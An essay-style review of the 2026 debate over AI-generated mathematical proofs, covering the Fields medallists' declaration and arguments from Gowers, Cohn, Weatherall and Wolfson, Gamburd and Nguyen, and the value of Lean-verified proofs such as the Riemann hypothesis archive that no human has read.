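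On the panel, Alex Kontorovich hoped for a golden age in which people would learn a great deal from AI. He pointed out that within about a week of the unit distance result, other mathematicians had used its ideas to settle an unrelated problem. Vakil was more worried about governments and universities using AI as an excuse to cut funding, which he said was already happening. When the hosts asked whether mathematics would still be fun if machines could do all of it better, Venkatesh answered that he had met people much better than him when he first arrived at graduate school and had been happy to spend his life on the subject anyway.

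Litt became more pessimistic over the same period. In March 2026, an interviewer on The World (2026) reminded him that a year earlier he had given AI only a 25% chance of matching the best human papers by 2030. Litt, who had already revised that forecast, said he had been "pretty skeptical just a year or two ago". In early August he attended a meeting of leading mathematicians at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he saw a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematical research, in which human expertise in the subject is "totally lost". He did not predict this outcome, but he had not raised the possibility in April 2025, when he expected mathematicians to survive the change.

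Others were still reassuring. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* classified most AI results as counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Its evidence of both the power and the limits of AI included an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that evidence was outdated after about three months.

### The September declaration

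On 8 September OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the reactions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. His listeners were angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

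On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a joint declaration, reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who had won it that July. They called the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned", arguing that solving problems is only a means to understanding. The medallists made understanding the primary goal, whereas the Leiden group had treated it in June as one value among several.

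Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, presents the declaration as the end of the week that began with Navier–Stokes. Tao did write that it grew out of discussions over the previous week, but the declaration names no theorem or company and refers to several months of AI results. Tao regretted having no time to consult more widely, as the Leiden group had done, but the medallists considered the matter urgent.

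By 16 September the website listed more than 7,200 signatories, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The medallists had gathered more than twice as many names in five days as the Leiden Declaration had in June. The fame of the first 25 signatories and that week's news probably explain much of the difference.

Opposition was also becoming more organised. In the same week, mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that people had felt for some time that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

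Tao's signature drew particular attention because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. On 9 September he looked back with mixed feelings on "that infamous advertisement". He wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI whether or not it was of value to society. His complaint was about how companies were using AI, and the declaration he signed still grants that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study and understanding".

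### Those who did not sign

Gowers (2026) published *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* on 17 September, and Tao also posted it on his own blog. Gowers agreed that mathematics was in crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But some mathematicians, including Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He also worried that mathematicians might become bitterly divided, and said he was not joining an opposing camp.

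Gowers disclosed that he had contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but that the company had never paid him. He also wrote that AI had removed one of the main motives for his own research. His group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove interesting theorems in order to make computers do the same, but language models could now prove such theorems without those insights. He still thought it was worth studying how people do it.

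Gowers named Tsimerman as another medallist who had not signed. Venkatesh's name is also missing from the original 25, but that alone does not show he declined.

Proofs and Prompts published two replies from mathematicians who accepted that understanding matters but disliked the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thought its objections to AI "will not age well", because what mathematicians count as understanding has changed many times before. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, found the declaration naive. He wrote that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals, and that leading mathematicians, Tao most of all, had spent years encouraging colleagues to engage with AI. Doğan also thought the medallists had missed a chance to change a profession that rewards people for the number of papers they publish.

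### After the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, with a four-page announcement. Ten days later the mathematician Christina Pagel described her reaction in the essay *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). She thought the truth of the hypothesis was "almost the least interesting thing" about the event, since hardly anyone had doubted it. Mathematicians had been proving theorems that assumed it for decades.

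She was struck by how well the models could reason, and by the fact that nobody knew what new ideas the proof contained. No person had read its 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge estimated that a version for human readers would run to more than 250,000 pages. Pagel expected it to contain unknown links between branches of mathematics, and perhaps new techniques, and called the difficulty of finding them the "extraction problem". Yu and Jia had asked in 2025 what it would mean to understand such a proof, while Pagel was asking how to get something useful out of a particular file.

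Pagel also tried to measure the change using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems. With Claude's help, she counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The 2026 total is uncertain because three of the 13 were not yet on Wikipedia's list, and her examples include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is a proposal in physics rather than a theorem. But the ten on the list are still about three times the usual number.

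Trust also remained a concern. Pagel noted that just under half of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI had released that year came with Lean proofs. Somebody still had to decide whether the rest were correct. The Riemann proof had been checked in Lean, but it lacked the explanation Litt had hoped for in April 2025.

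## Why would a correct proof that nobody understands serve mathematics poorly?

The missing explanation matters only if explanation is what people want from a proof. The 25 Fields medallists behind the September 2026 declaration think it is, and the text that Tao posted contains the outline of an argument. Its premises, with what follows from them, are:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is human understanding.
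2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because nobody could do it without a new insight.
3. AI systems can now solve such problems without any person gaining the insight.
4. So the number of problems solved no longer measures progress towards the goal.
5. If people keep racing to solve problems anyway, they can damage the things that understanding depends on.

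The medallists leave the reason in premise 2 and the inference in 4 for readers to supply, but the argument needs both.

### What a solved problem used to show

Premise 1 has prominent supporters. Peter Scholze, who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics and signed the Leiden Declaration, had already said in June that mathematical research aims at human understanding. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes his conclusion that "mathematics can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians". Scholze compares ideas to children, who need years of care. He thinks about his own ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped to write the declaration, also calls expanding human understanding the field's "primary goal" in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

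Harris offered some evidence for this in "Knowledge Collapse", an essay in Boston Review that same month. Nine out of ten of his department's grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation this year had the word "understand" in the abstract. That is weak evidence, because people write grant proposals to persuade funders. The essay also complicates the premise by opening with two Belgian mathematicians who said they did mathematics because they liked it, or because it let them earn a living by playing. Harris remarks that mathematicians usually look for "a more respectable name" for what they are after, and often choose "understanding". So the premise may partly describe how mathematicians justify their work to others. Gowers, who cares most about solving problems, doesn't accept the premise for himself, and no evidence could show that he is wrong about what he values.

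The premise is about human understanding, so it doesn't matter here whether an AI system understands its own proof. A proof that only the AI system understands does not advance the medallists' goal.

Premise 2 explains why, if understanding was the goal, mathematicians paid so much attention to famous problems. The declaration calls these problems "landmarks and lighthouses" for measuring how well people understand the subject. A problem usually became famous because able people had tried the known methods and failed. Solving it therefore took something new, which the solver could then explain to others. The community worked through the solution in talks and simplified versions until, ideally, a student could read it in a textbook.

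The medallists call a solution "a certain sign" of new insights, which is too strong. The computer search behind the four colour theorem is one exception, and some much older solutions also gave people less than they wanted. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares the nineteenth-century mathematicians Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that equations of degree five have no general formula like the quadratic formula. Galois then used the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations can be solved by such a formula. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while Abel's original proof, Klainerman writes, "has been essentially forgotten". Still, solutions were usually a good sign of understanding, which is all the argument requires.

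The mathematician Matt Baker (2026) asks in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* whether the goal is understanding or new truths, and whether society values mathematicians for their theorems or for the students they train. He answers "all of the above", but adds that mathematicians have long used some of these as proxies for others without thinking the distinctions through. In the past, people rarely had to choose, because nobody could develop a powerful theory without also learning to think like a mathematician.

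Premise 3 describes what happened with the Riemann hypothesis. It requires only that a solution can arrive before any person has grasped the ideas in it. AI proofs can still contain ideas, and the declaration itself refers to "AI-conceived ideas". If that can happen, Christina Pagel's count of 13 famous problems solved in 2026 shows how many questions now have answers, but it is little evidence of how much better anyone understands the subject.

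Premise 5 is a prediction and the least secure part of the argument. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground". One reason is that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work. Other mathematicians then have to do that work, and if too few are willing, the ideas don't reach the next generation. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, said that OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October had "annihilated" his field of research. That was one expert's immediate reaction, but it resembles Thurston's account of people leaving foliations after he proved the main theorems.

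András Juhász of the University of Oxford suspects that much of this concern comes from mathematicians' fear for their jobs. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that he shares this fear, but that many critics confuse it with the aim of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

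This is a good objection to reserving problems for people, but the medallists don't ask for that. Neither does the mathematician Henry Cohn, who spent years on a sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) writes that he would have liked to solve it himself, but that her solution was a net gain for everyone, including him, because it opened up new work he could contribute to. So if premise 5 is right, the damage comes from solutions that people can't learn from or don't have time to learn from.

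All this concerns how to measure the progress of a whole field and does not settle how much is wrong with a single correct proof that nobody understands. Some critics think such a proof has no value in itself, others that it has little use, and others that relying on it would make mathematics a matter of authority.

### No value in itself

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), a philosopher and a mathematician, make the most uncompromising case in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof correct if it can be translated into a formal proof, and say it has epistemic value if it can do the jobs that proofs do, and should do, in mathematical practice.

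To serve mathematics well, a proof must not only be correct but also establish a theorem that interests mathematicians and help them understand the things they study. A program could print correct sums forever without doing either.

Weatherall and Wolfson use productive mistakes to show that correctness isn't necessary. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper launched algebraic topology, the study of shapes by algebraic means, but the paper and its supplements contained many errors. The most famous was a claim that, roughly, any three-dimensional space that passes a certain algebraic test must be a sphere. Poincaré later found a counterexample, which led him to the better question now known as the Poincaré conjecture. By Weatherall and Wolfson's count, work on that conjecture and its extensions earned three Fields Medals and a fourth that the winner declined. They conclude that the value of proof lies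 in looking for proofs, testing them and responding to them, and that a written proof matters for what it contributes to that activity.

An anonymous reviewer of Weatherall and Wolfson's paper objected that a well-written AI proof of a difficult conjecture would surely be worth much more than the work of a lone genius who solved the same problem and told nobody. Weatherall and Wolfson agreed, but only because other people could engage with the AI proof. If nobody could, they replied, even a flawless AI proof would have "no value at all".

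A stronger objection is that people can use a theorem without engaging with its proof. Mathematicians had spent decades proving results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...". The proof in November removed the "if" from all of these, although nobody had read it. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable because the theorem can help prove others. But they also write that proofs no human can understand "do not contribute to the activity mathematicians are engaged in". These claims are hard to reconcile, since proving further theorems is part of that activity.

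The best reply on their behalf is that the benefit comes from knowing the theorem is true, so a trustworthy oracle that answered "yes" would have removed the same "if". Harris's essay, written five months before the Riemann proof, suggests that this might do little to satisfy people who share his view. He thought that computer calculations had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose, but that mathematicians wanted to know why it was true. The hypothesis implies that the primes are, in a certain sense, as randomly distributed as possible, and Harris, adapting a principle of Gowers's, held that there must be a reason for this. The proof has 17 million lines, and Harris had reported that many colleagues imagined an AI proof of the hypothesis as a nightmare, a million lines long, that would mark the defeat of human understanding.

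This reply preserves the claim that a proof nobody understands has no value *in itself*, but turns it into a claim about what people should ultimately care about. Duminil-Copin compares the difference to that between being flown to the summit of Everest and climbing it. The comparison will persuade people who climb for the sake of climbing, but a surveyor who needs a measurement from the summit would be glad of the flight. Mathematicians could likewise agree on what the Riemann proof has made possible and still disagree about its worth, and no evidence would settle their disagreement.

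Weatherall and Wolfson imagine a future AI system that writes readable proofs, chooses interesting questions, and adjusts its choices as mathematicians' interests change. They still think something would be missing, because people would not have arrived at the theorems through their own deepening understanding. Here their argument depends even more clearly on values, and it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doesn't already value that process.

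### Little use without understanding

Cohn makes a claim that is easier to test: he thinks that "understanding and utility are inseparable", so even someone who only wants useful results needs understanding. People who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The question non-mathematicians ask a mathematician probably isn't the one whose answer would help them most, and a mathematician working alone is unlikely to give them the answer they need. Cohn thinks this is why applied mathematics so often requires close collaboration.

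The same could apply within mathematics. Someone who has seen the L-shaped layers behind the odd-number formula can ask whether the method works for cubes, but would have no particular reason to ask if they knew only that Lean accepted the formula.

Cohn also argues that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively. Even after a discoverer has written a clear account, other people have to rework the ideas for themselves, which takes an enormous collective effort. Without it, the discovery is "just words on a page". He thinks current AI models make this work harder because they are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Even when their output is correct and contains important new ideas, it is often what he calls "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. People also produce slop in the early stages, but they try to improve on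 it. Cohn's title borrows a programmers' term for work that somebody skips to save time and that has to be done later, usually with more effort.

Klainerman shares much of Cohn's outlook, but he raises one good objection in his article. He would welcome an AI system that could carry an approach through to a complete proof, because he could then digest the proof, pick out its main ideas and develop them further. Mathematicians did something like this within about a week of the unit distance result. Cohn could reply that both cases support him, since the proof becomes useful once people understand it. But they also limit his point, because the debt of understanding may be small if a proof is readable and enough people want to read it.

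A more serious objection is that AI might choose the questions as well. Klainerman reports that Jacob Tsimerman, in his lecture at the Philadelphia congress, predicted that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. There is already some evidence of this. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved a long list of famous statements in number theory. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he wrote that the key had been to find "the right definition", after which "everything was ready". Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the search for that definition Claude did. But if AI systems can find the right concepts and questions, mathematics might keep producing useful results with much less human understanding than Cohn thinks it needs.

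Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a language model predicts what mathematicians already find interesting from a fixed body of text, whereas real interests change as people learn more. This may have fairly described models trained only to continue text, but developers now also train models by trial and error. They give no reason why a system's sense of what is interesting could not develop too.

Cohn's reasoning gives a better answer. A question's usefulness depends on what people need, and they have to understand a good deal to recognise their needs or judge an AI system's suggestions. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman of Princeton University (2026) objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because that turns mathematicians into spectators. He wants them to decide what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the piece on his blog, describes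 choosing which mathematics is interesting as "a final stronghold" for people.

Klainerman thinks the Navier–Stokes problem shows what goes wrong when people fixate on a famous question. He considers the solutions in OpenAI's proof "highly unphysical" and probably unstable, and so of little use for understanding real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids stay well behaved for all time from all but some exceptional starting conditions. Seeing that this is a better question takes an expert's understanding of fluids. But people chose the original question, so human understanding doesn't guarantee good questions.

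Evidence from the next decade could test Cohn's claim. If mathematicians, or AI systems working for them, keep finding fruitful questions in fields whose main theorems have proofs that nobody understands, then understanding those proofs was less necessary than he thought. If people mostly use the theorems to remove assumptions from existing results, and the fields otherwise produce little new work, he was right. The Riemann proof is only a few weeks old, so it is too soon to tell.

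### Theorems held on trust

Alexander Gamburd worries about what it would mean to believe a theorem whose proof nobody understands. He distinguishes two senses of the word "proof". A demonstration shows someone why a statement is true, while a certificate makes the statement certain but need not show anyone why. He argues that for three centuries, apart from a few contested exceptions, there was almost no need to tell them apart, because mathematicians could become certain of a statement only through a demonstration.

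Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true but the people who accept it can't comprehend it and rely on the authority of the person or procedure that certified it. He takes the idea from medieval theology. Thomas Aquinas distinguished truths about God that human reason can reach from those that exceed it, which people accept on faith. Gamburd argues that for Enlightenment thinkers, mathematics showed that people could have knowledge without such faith, because anyone with patience could follow Euclid's reasoning.

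Gamburd thinks accepting unreadable proofs would turn mathematics back towards faith, but he doesn't object to using machines. In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI to help construct solutions to fluid equations, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in half an hour on the telephone. Gamburd considers their work fully legible.

Gamburd anticipates the objection that mathematicians already accept results they haven't checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that no researcher can personally verify everything a new piece of work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. Gamburd replies that this trust resembles a promissory note, because a readable demonstration exists and anyone with the right training could ask to see it. Nobody could ever get such a demonstration from an unreadable proof,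 so it remains an article of faith.

The distinction is useful, but less sharp than the two images suggest. Nobody could read the 200-terabyte colouring proof either, although people understood its strategy. A team might also divide up a proof that no individual could finish, so that the community could work through all of it together.

A better objection is that a computer-checked proof depends less on authority than an ordinary one. Gamburd names two authorities behind an unreadable proof, the Lean checker and the company that owns the AI system. But Schiller's independent check of the Riemann archive showed that people don't have to trust the company. Readers of an ordinary journal article have no comparable way to check the referees' judgement. The Simons Foundation article presents Lean as a remedy for the trust problem for much the same reason.

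In practice, this independence depends on somebody checking the Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code written by AI is real evidence only after certain tests. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and by 12 November nobody had systematically run those tests on it. Until someone does, people who cite the results are trusting OpenAI to some extent.

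Even after someone has run every test, Gamburd can still reply that a certificate shows only that "the route is not blocked". That is true, but in saying so he concedes that people no longer accept the theorem on a company's word. They still don't know why it is true, so his objection is again about the proof's value rather than about authority. I think Gamburd's argument about explanation is stronger. If a proof is too long to read, people who want to know why the theorem holds may have to question the AI system that wrote it. The company controls access to that system, even though anyone can run the checker, and Gamburd expects the company's own mathematicians to be first in line.

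This version mixes questions of fact with a question of value. The factual questions are whether a trained person could follow a given proof and whether outsiders can check or question it without the company's help. The question of value is whether it is bad to accept a theorem on trust when that trust is well founded.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The same complaints can be made about a human author, and the abc conjecture provides a well-known test case. It concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, and their product is 330. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is smaller than 9. The conjecture limits how often such exceptions can be extreme. If the product is raised to any fixed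 power above 1, even slightly above 1, c is still larger in only finitely many cases.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers on his inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he says proves the abc conjecture. Most experts couldn't follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in the argument. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) attributes the dispute to mathematical misunderstandings and social dynamics.

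A Japanese team called Project LANA has been working at full scale since September 2024 to prepare IUT theory for checking in Lean. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the team's interim report from July. Many members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 in the third paper follows from Theorem 3.11. They thought the papers did not clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The team has suspended judgement, saying that the step may contain a real gap or that its own members may not yet understand the theory deeply enough.

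On Weatherall and Wolfson's account, Mochizuki's papers could have value even if they are wrong. For example, Project LANA is building a Lean library for the branch of geometry the papers use, which counts as a contribution to the wider activity of mathematics. A valid proof that led to no further work would count for less. But number theorists have spent much of the past 14 years trying to find out whether the papers prove the conjecture, which suggests that they also care a great deal about the answer. Weatherall and Wolfson can partly explain this, because they agree that justifying a theorem ultimately takes a correct argument. Still, the number theorists' concern with correctness is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sound proof is worth nothing until people engage with it.

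The case also reverses Gamburd's worry. Mathematicians did not accept the conjecture on Mochizuki's authority, though he was already respected. But outsiders can't follow the argument, so they have to weigh his word against Scholze's. A formal proof would give them better evidence than either man's reputation. Mochizuki now favours one too. His *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) describes Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and includes skeletal code for a step leading to the disputed corollary. If anyone completes the formalization, critics will be able to point to the exact line they reject, or find that there isn't one.

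Cohn uses Mochizuki's proof as an example of his claim. He hasn't studied the papers, so he gives Mochizuki the benefit of the doubt and assumes the proof is valid. Even then, he writes, it has not had the impact one would hope for, because Mochizuki has not been able to bridge the gap in understanding. But other mathematicians don't assume the proof is valid. They may have declined to build on it because they doubt it, and they might have used the theorem readily if they had been sure it was true. The case therefore can't show that a proof people trust but don't understand would have as little impact.

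Alpöge's announcement may soon provide a cleaner comparison, because the abc conjecture is on his list. By 8 December he had released only the statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof, although Daniel Litt expected the proofs to follow shortly. If Alpöge's proof passes Lean's kernel and nobody can follow it, number theorists will have a proof of the conjecture that they can trust without understanding. If Cohn is right, they would still get little from it beyond the fact that the conjecture is true.

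## Why might correctness and progress be enough?

A number theorist who just wants to cite the abc conjecture needs to know only that it is true. Some people in this debate would take much the same attitude to AI proofs in general. Thomas Hales, whose team spent more than ten years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

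Only a proof can make people certain that a theorem holds in infinitely many cases. Once they are certain, anyone who understands the statement can use the theorem, and whatever they correctly derive from it is also true. A proof that a kernel has accepted provides this certainty even if nobody has read it. On this view, an AI system that proves theorems people care about is advancing mathematics, and the explanations can come later.

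Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind supports this conclusion in the reply to the Fields medallists that Proofs and Prompts republished. The reply is short, but it makes four separate claims:

1. What counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has changed before and will change again.
2. Experts already build on theorems whose proofs they have not digested.
3. Truths are worth having whether or not anyone grasps them.
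4. If AI makes prized problems easy, the people who used to solve them lose prestige, but nobody loses any knowledge.

### Standards that have changed

Nguyen's history begins with geometric construction and moves on to symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. It ends with the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

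Mathematicians have changed their minds about what they will accept. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts that Isaac Newton first worked out calculus with algebra but refused to publish it until he could present it geometrically. In 2022 Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the idea of grounding mathematical truth in geometry now "seems quaint". Algebra began as a set of techniques for solving problems, and people only later studied it for its own sake. Someone could reasonably hope that people will likewise use AI proofs first and understand them afterwards.

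But Newton's contemporaries could have checked his algebra with a pen. Nguyen's later examples are closer to an AI proof that nobody understands, since nobody could follow every case of the four colour proof, though even there people had planned the work. Accepting a proof that nobody can read and whose strategy nobody knows would be a bigger change than any of these. The history shows that mathematicians can revise their standards, but not whether they should revise them in this direction. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want the opposite change, which is to define a proof as something that people can share, follow and gain insight from. If standards of proof are open to change, Nguyen can't reject that definition just because it is new.

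Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University made a more radical case for computer mathematics long before language models could prove anything. He has named his computer, which he calls Shalosh B. Ekhad, as a co-author for decades. In 1990 he and Herbert Wilf published a method that lets a program prove many formulas for sums. One of the simplest is that the entries in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to 2ⁿ, as in 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8. Write C(n, k) for entry k of row n. Dividing each entry by 2ⁿ gives a function F, and the claim becomes that every row of F adds up to 1. The program searches for a second function, G, that makes the last line here true:

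```
F(n, k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ
G(n, k) = −C(n, k−1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹
F(n+1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k+1) − G(n, k)
```

When we sum the last line over all k, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave zero, so each row of F has the same sum as the row before. Row 0 adds up to 1, so every row does. A reader can confirm the last line with a little algebra and still miss the simple reason for the formula, which is that every entry in Pascal's triangle is added to two entries in the row below.

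Zeilberger's 1993 essay "Theorems for a Price" predicted that mathematicians would one day settle for near-certainty because complete proofs would take too much computing time. He imagined a future paper reporting that Goldbach's conjecture was true with probability above 0.99999 and that a full proof would cost $10 billion. So far the opposite has happened, as computer-checked proofs have become much cheaper and the Riemann archive gives mathematicians full rigour without an explanation.

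### Counting primes with an unread proof

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of whether a truth is worth knowing when nobody understands its proof, because mathematicians have already worked out many of its consequences.

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these densities, by integrating 1/log t up to x, gives the logarithmic integral li(x), which is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that the percentage error of this estimate shrinks towards zero. The Riemann hypothesis gives much tighter control over the error. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards:

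```
| (number of primes up to x) − li(x) | < √x · log x / (8π)
```

There are 78,498 primes up to a million. According to *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an anonymous fact check by plusbeauxjours, li(x) differs from that count by 130, while the error bound, √x log x / (8π), is about 550. For x = 10¹⁰, the bound is about 91,600 and the actual difference is about 3,100.

Nobody needed the hypothesis for either of these cases, because people have counted the primes that far. Daniel Johnston had used partial computer checks of the hypothesis to establish Schoenfeld's bound up to about 10²⁶. The November proof extends the bound to every larger x. The number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ has 98 digits, and no one will find it by counting. Schoenfeld's bound now guarantees that li(x) gives about the first 46 of those digits. Until 20 November this guarantee depended on the hypothesis,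 and it would be no stronger if somebody understood the proof.

The same two quantities show why mathematicians distrust evidence like the computer checks, even when it seems to leave little room for doubt. In every case up to 10¹⁹, li(x) is larger than the actual count of primes. This pattern might be taken for a law, and only a proof could show otherwise. According to plusbeauxjours, mathematicians have proved that it fails somewhere around 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

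The release also covered part of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the archive proves it for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, and that these theorems passed his checks too. According to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this means that if the primes up to x are sorted by their remainder on division by some fixed number, the number of primes in each group strays from its estimate by only about √x. Dividing by 10, for example, sorts the primes by last digit, which is 1, 3, 7 or 9 for all of them except 2 and 5. The result also helps computer science, because Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number is prime was sure to be fast and always right only if this version of the hypothesis held, although other mathematicians found a different test in 2002 that didn't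 need it.

The release does not help with results that depend on wider versions of the hypothesis. One such result concerns repeating decimals. The decimal for 1/7, 0.142857..., repeats after six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. For 13 the longest possible cycle is twelve digits, but 1/13 also repeats after six. Emil Artin conjectured in effect that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved this assuming the hypothesis for functions attached to certain larger number systems, and Dirichlet L-functions do not cover those functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, but someone who knows only that the November theorems are true, and not how the proof works, can't judge whether he is right.

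Other people have no use for the theorem. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), Sophie Schmieg says the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. To make a key for the widely used RSA system, a program tries random numbers until it finds primes, so its designers want to know how many tries to expect. Among numbers of 1,024 binary digits, about one in 710 is prime. They already knew that from the 1896 theorem, and a sharper error bound makes no practical difference to them.

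Whether a truth is useful therefore depends on whether anyone has a question that it answers. Schoenfeld's bound is valuable because he knew what the hypothesis said, asked what it implied about counting primes, and worked out an explicit formula. Nguyen's wording allows for this, since Nguyen says AI should generate truths "that we find useful". Schoenfeld's example supports the claim that people can benefit from a theorem without understanding its *proof*, but they still have to understand its statement and enough of the surrounding mathematics to use it.

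The same is true when the result is an object rather than a theorem. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes searching with collaborators for a particular object for more than two years. A colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, then found it in 43 hours of computing, using a method that ChatGPT had generated. The method worked inside the Monster group, the largest of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification of finite simple groups. The collaborators wanted the object itself, so it was just as useful to them even though a machine had devised the method. But they already knew what to look for and could recognise it once Rizzoli found it.

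### Black boxes

Nguyen is also right that mathematicians "routinely" rely on theorems they don't fully understand. Without this black-box use, nobody could get far in a modern field. Nguyen infers that building on formally verified machine proofs expands the mathematical toolkit.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how well using a theorem as a black box can work, and where it can go wrong. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, and mathematicians in other areas began to cite the theorem. But a large part of the proof, on quasithin groups, was unfinished until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing argument, about 1,200 pages long, in 2004. Relying on the theorem for those two decades did no serious harm because it was true, but only specialists who knew the proof could have noticed the gap or filled it.

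Formal proof deals with this problem better than specialists did. A kernel would have rejected the classification in 1983. A formal statement also lists every assumption, so users are less likely to apply the theorem where it doesn't hold. Someone who cites the Riemann archive today probably has better reason to trust that the result is correct than someone who cited the classification in 1990 did.

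In other ways they are worse off. The person citing the classification could have asked Aschbacher whether the argument would extend to a slightly different case, or could have spent a few years learning it. No one can yet answer such questions about the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can divide up the work by using theorems that others understand, but when nobody understands a theorem, part of that work has not been done.

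This matters less if an AI system can also prove the slightly stronger theorem a number theorist needs, because then nobody has to adapt the original argument by hand. The November release gives some support to this idea, because it included the Dirichlet version alongside the original hypothesis. But the number theorist would still have Cohn's problem of knowing what to ask for, and people often learn that by noticing that a proof doesn't need one of its assumptions.

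Nguyen responds to such worries by saying that understanding is "not canonical but relative", which has some merit. The philosophical paper *Mathematical understanding* argues that a theory of understanding should be a theory of people's abilities to think and reason mathematically, and people can have some of these abilities without others. Number theorists understand the Riemann hypothesis well in that they can state it, derive consequences from it and explain why it matters, but they can't yet adapt a proof of it. On this view, though, whether somebody can adapt a proof is a plain fact, even if understanding is relative in other respects.

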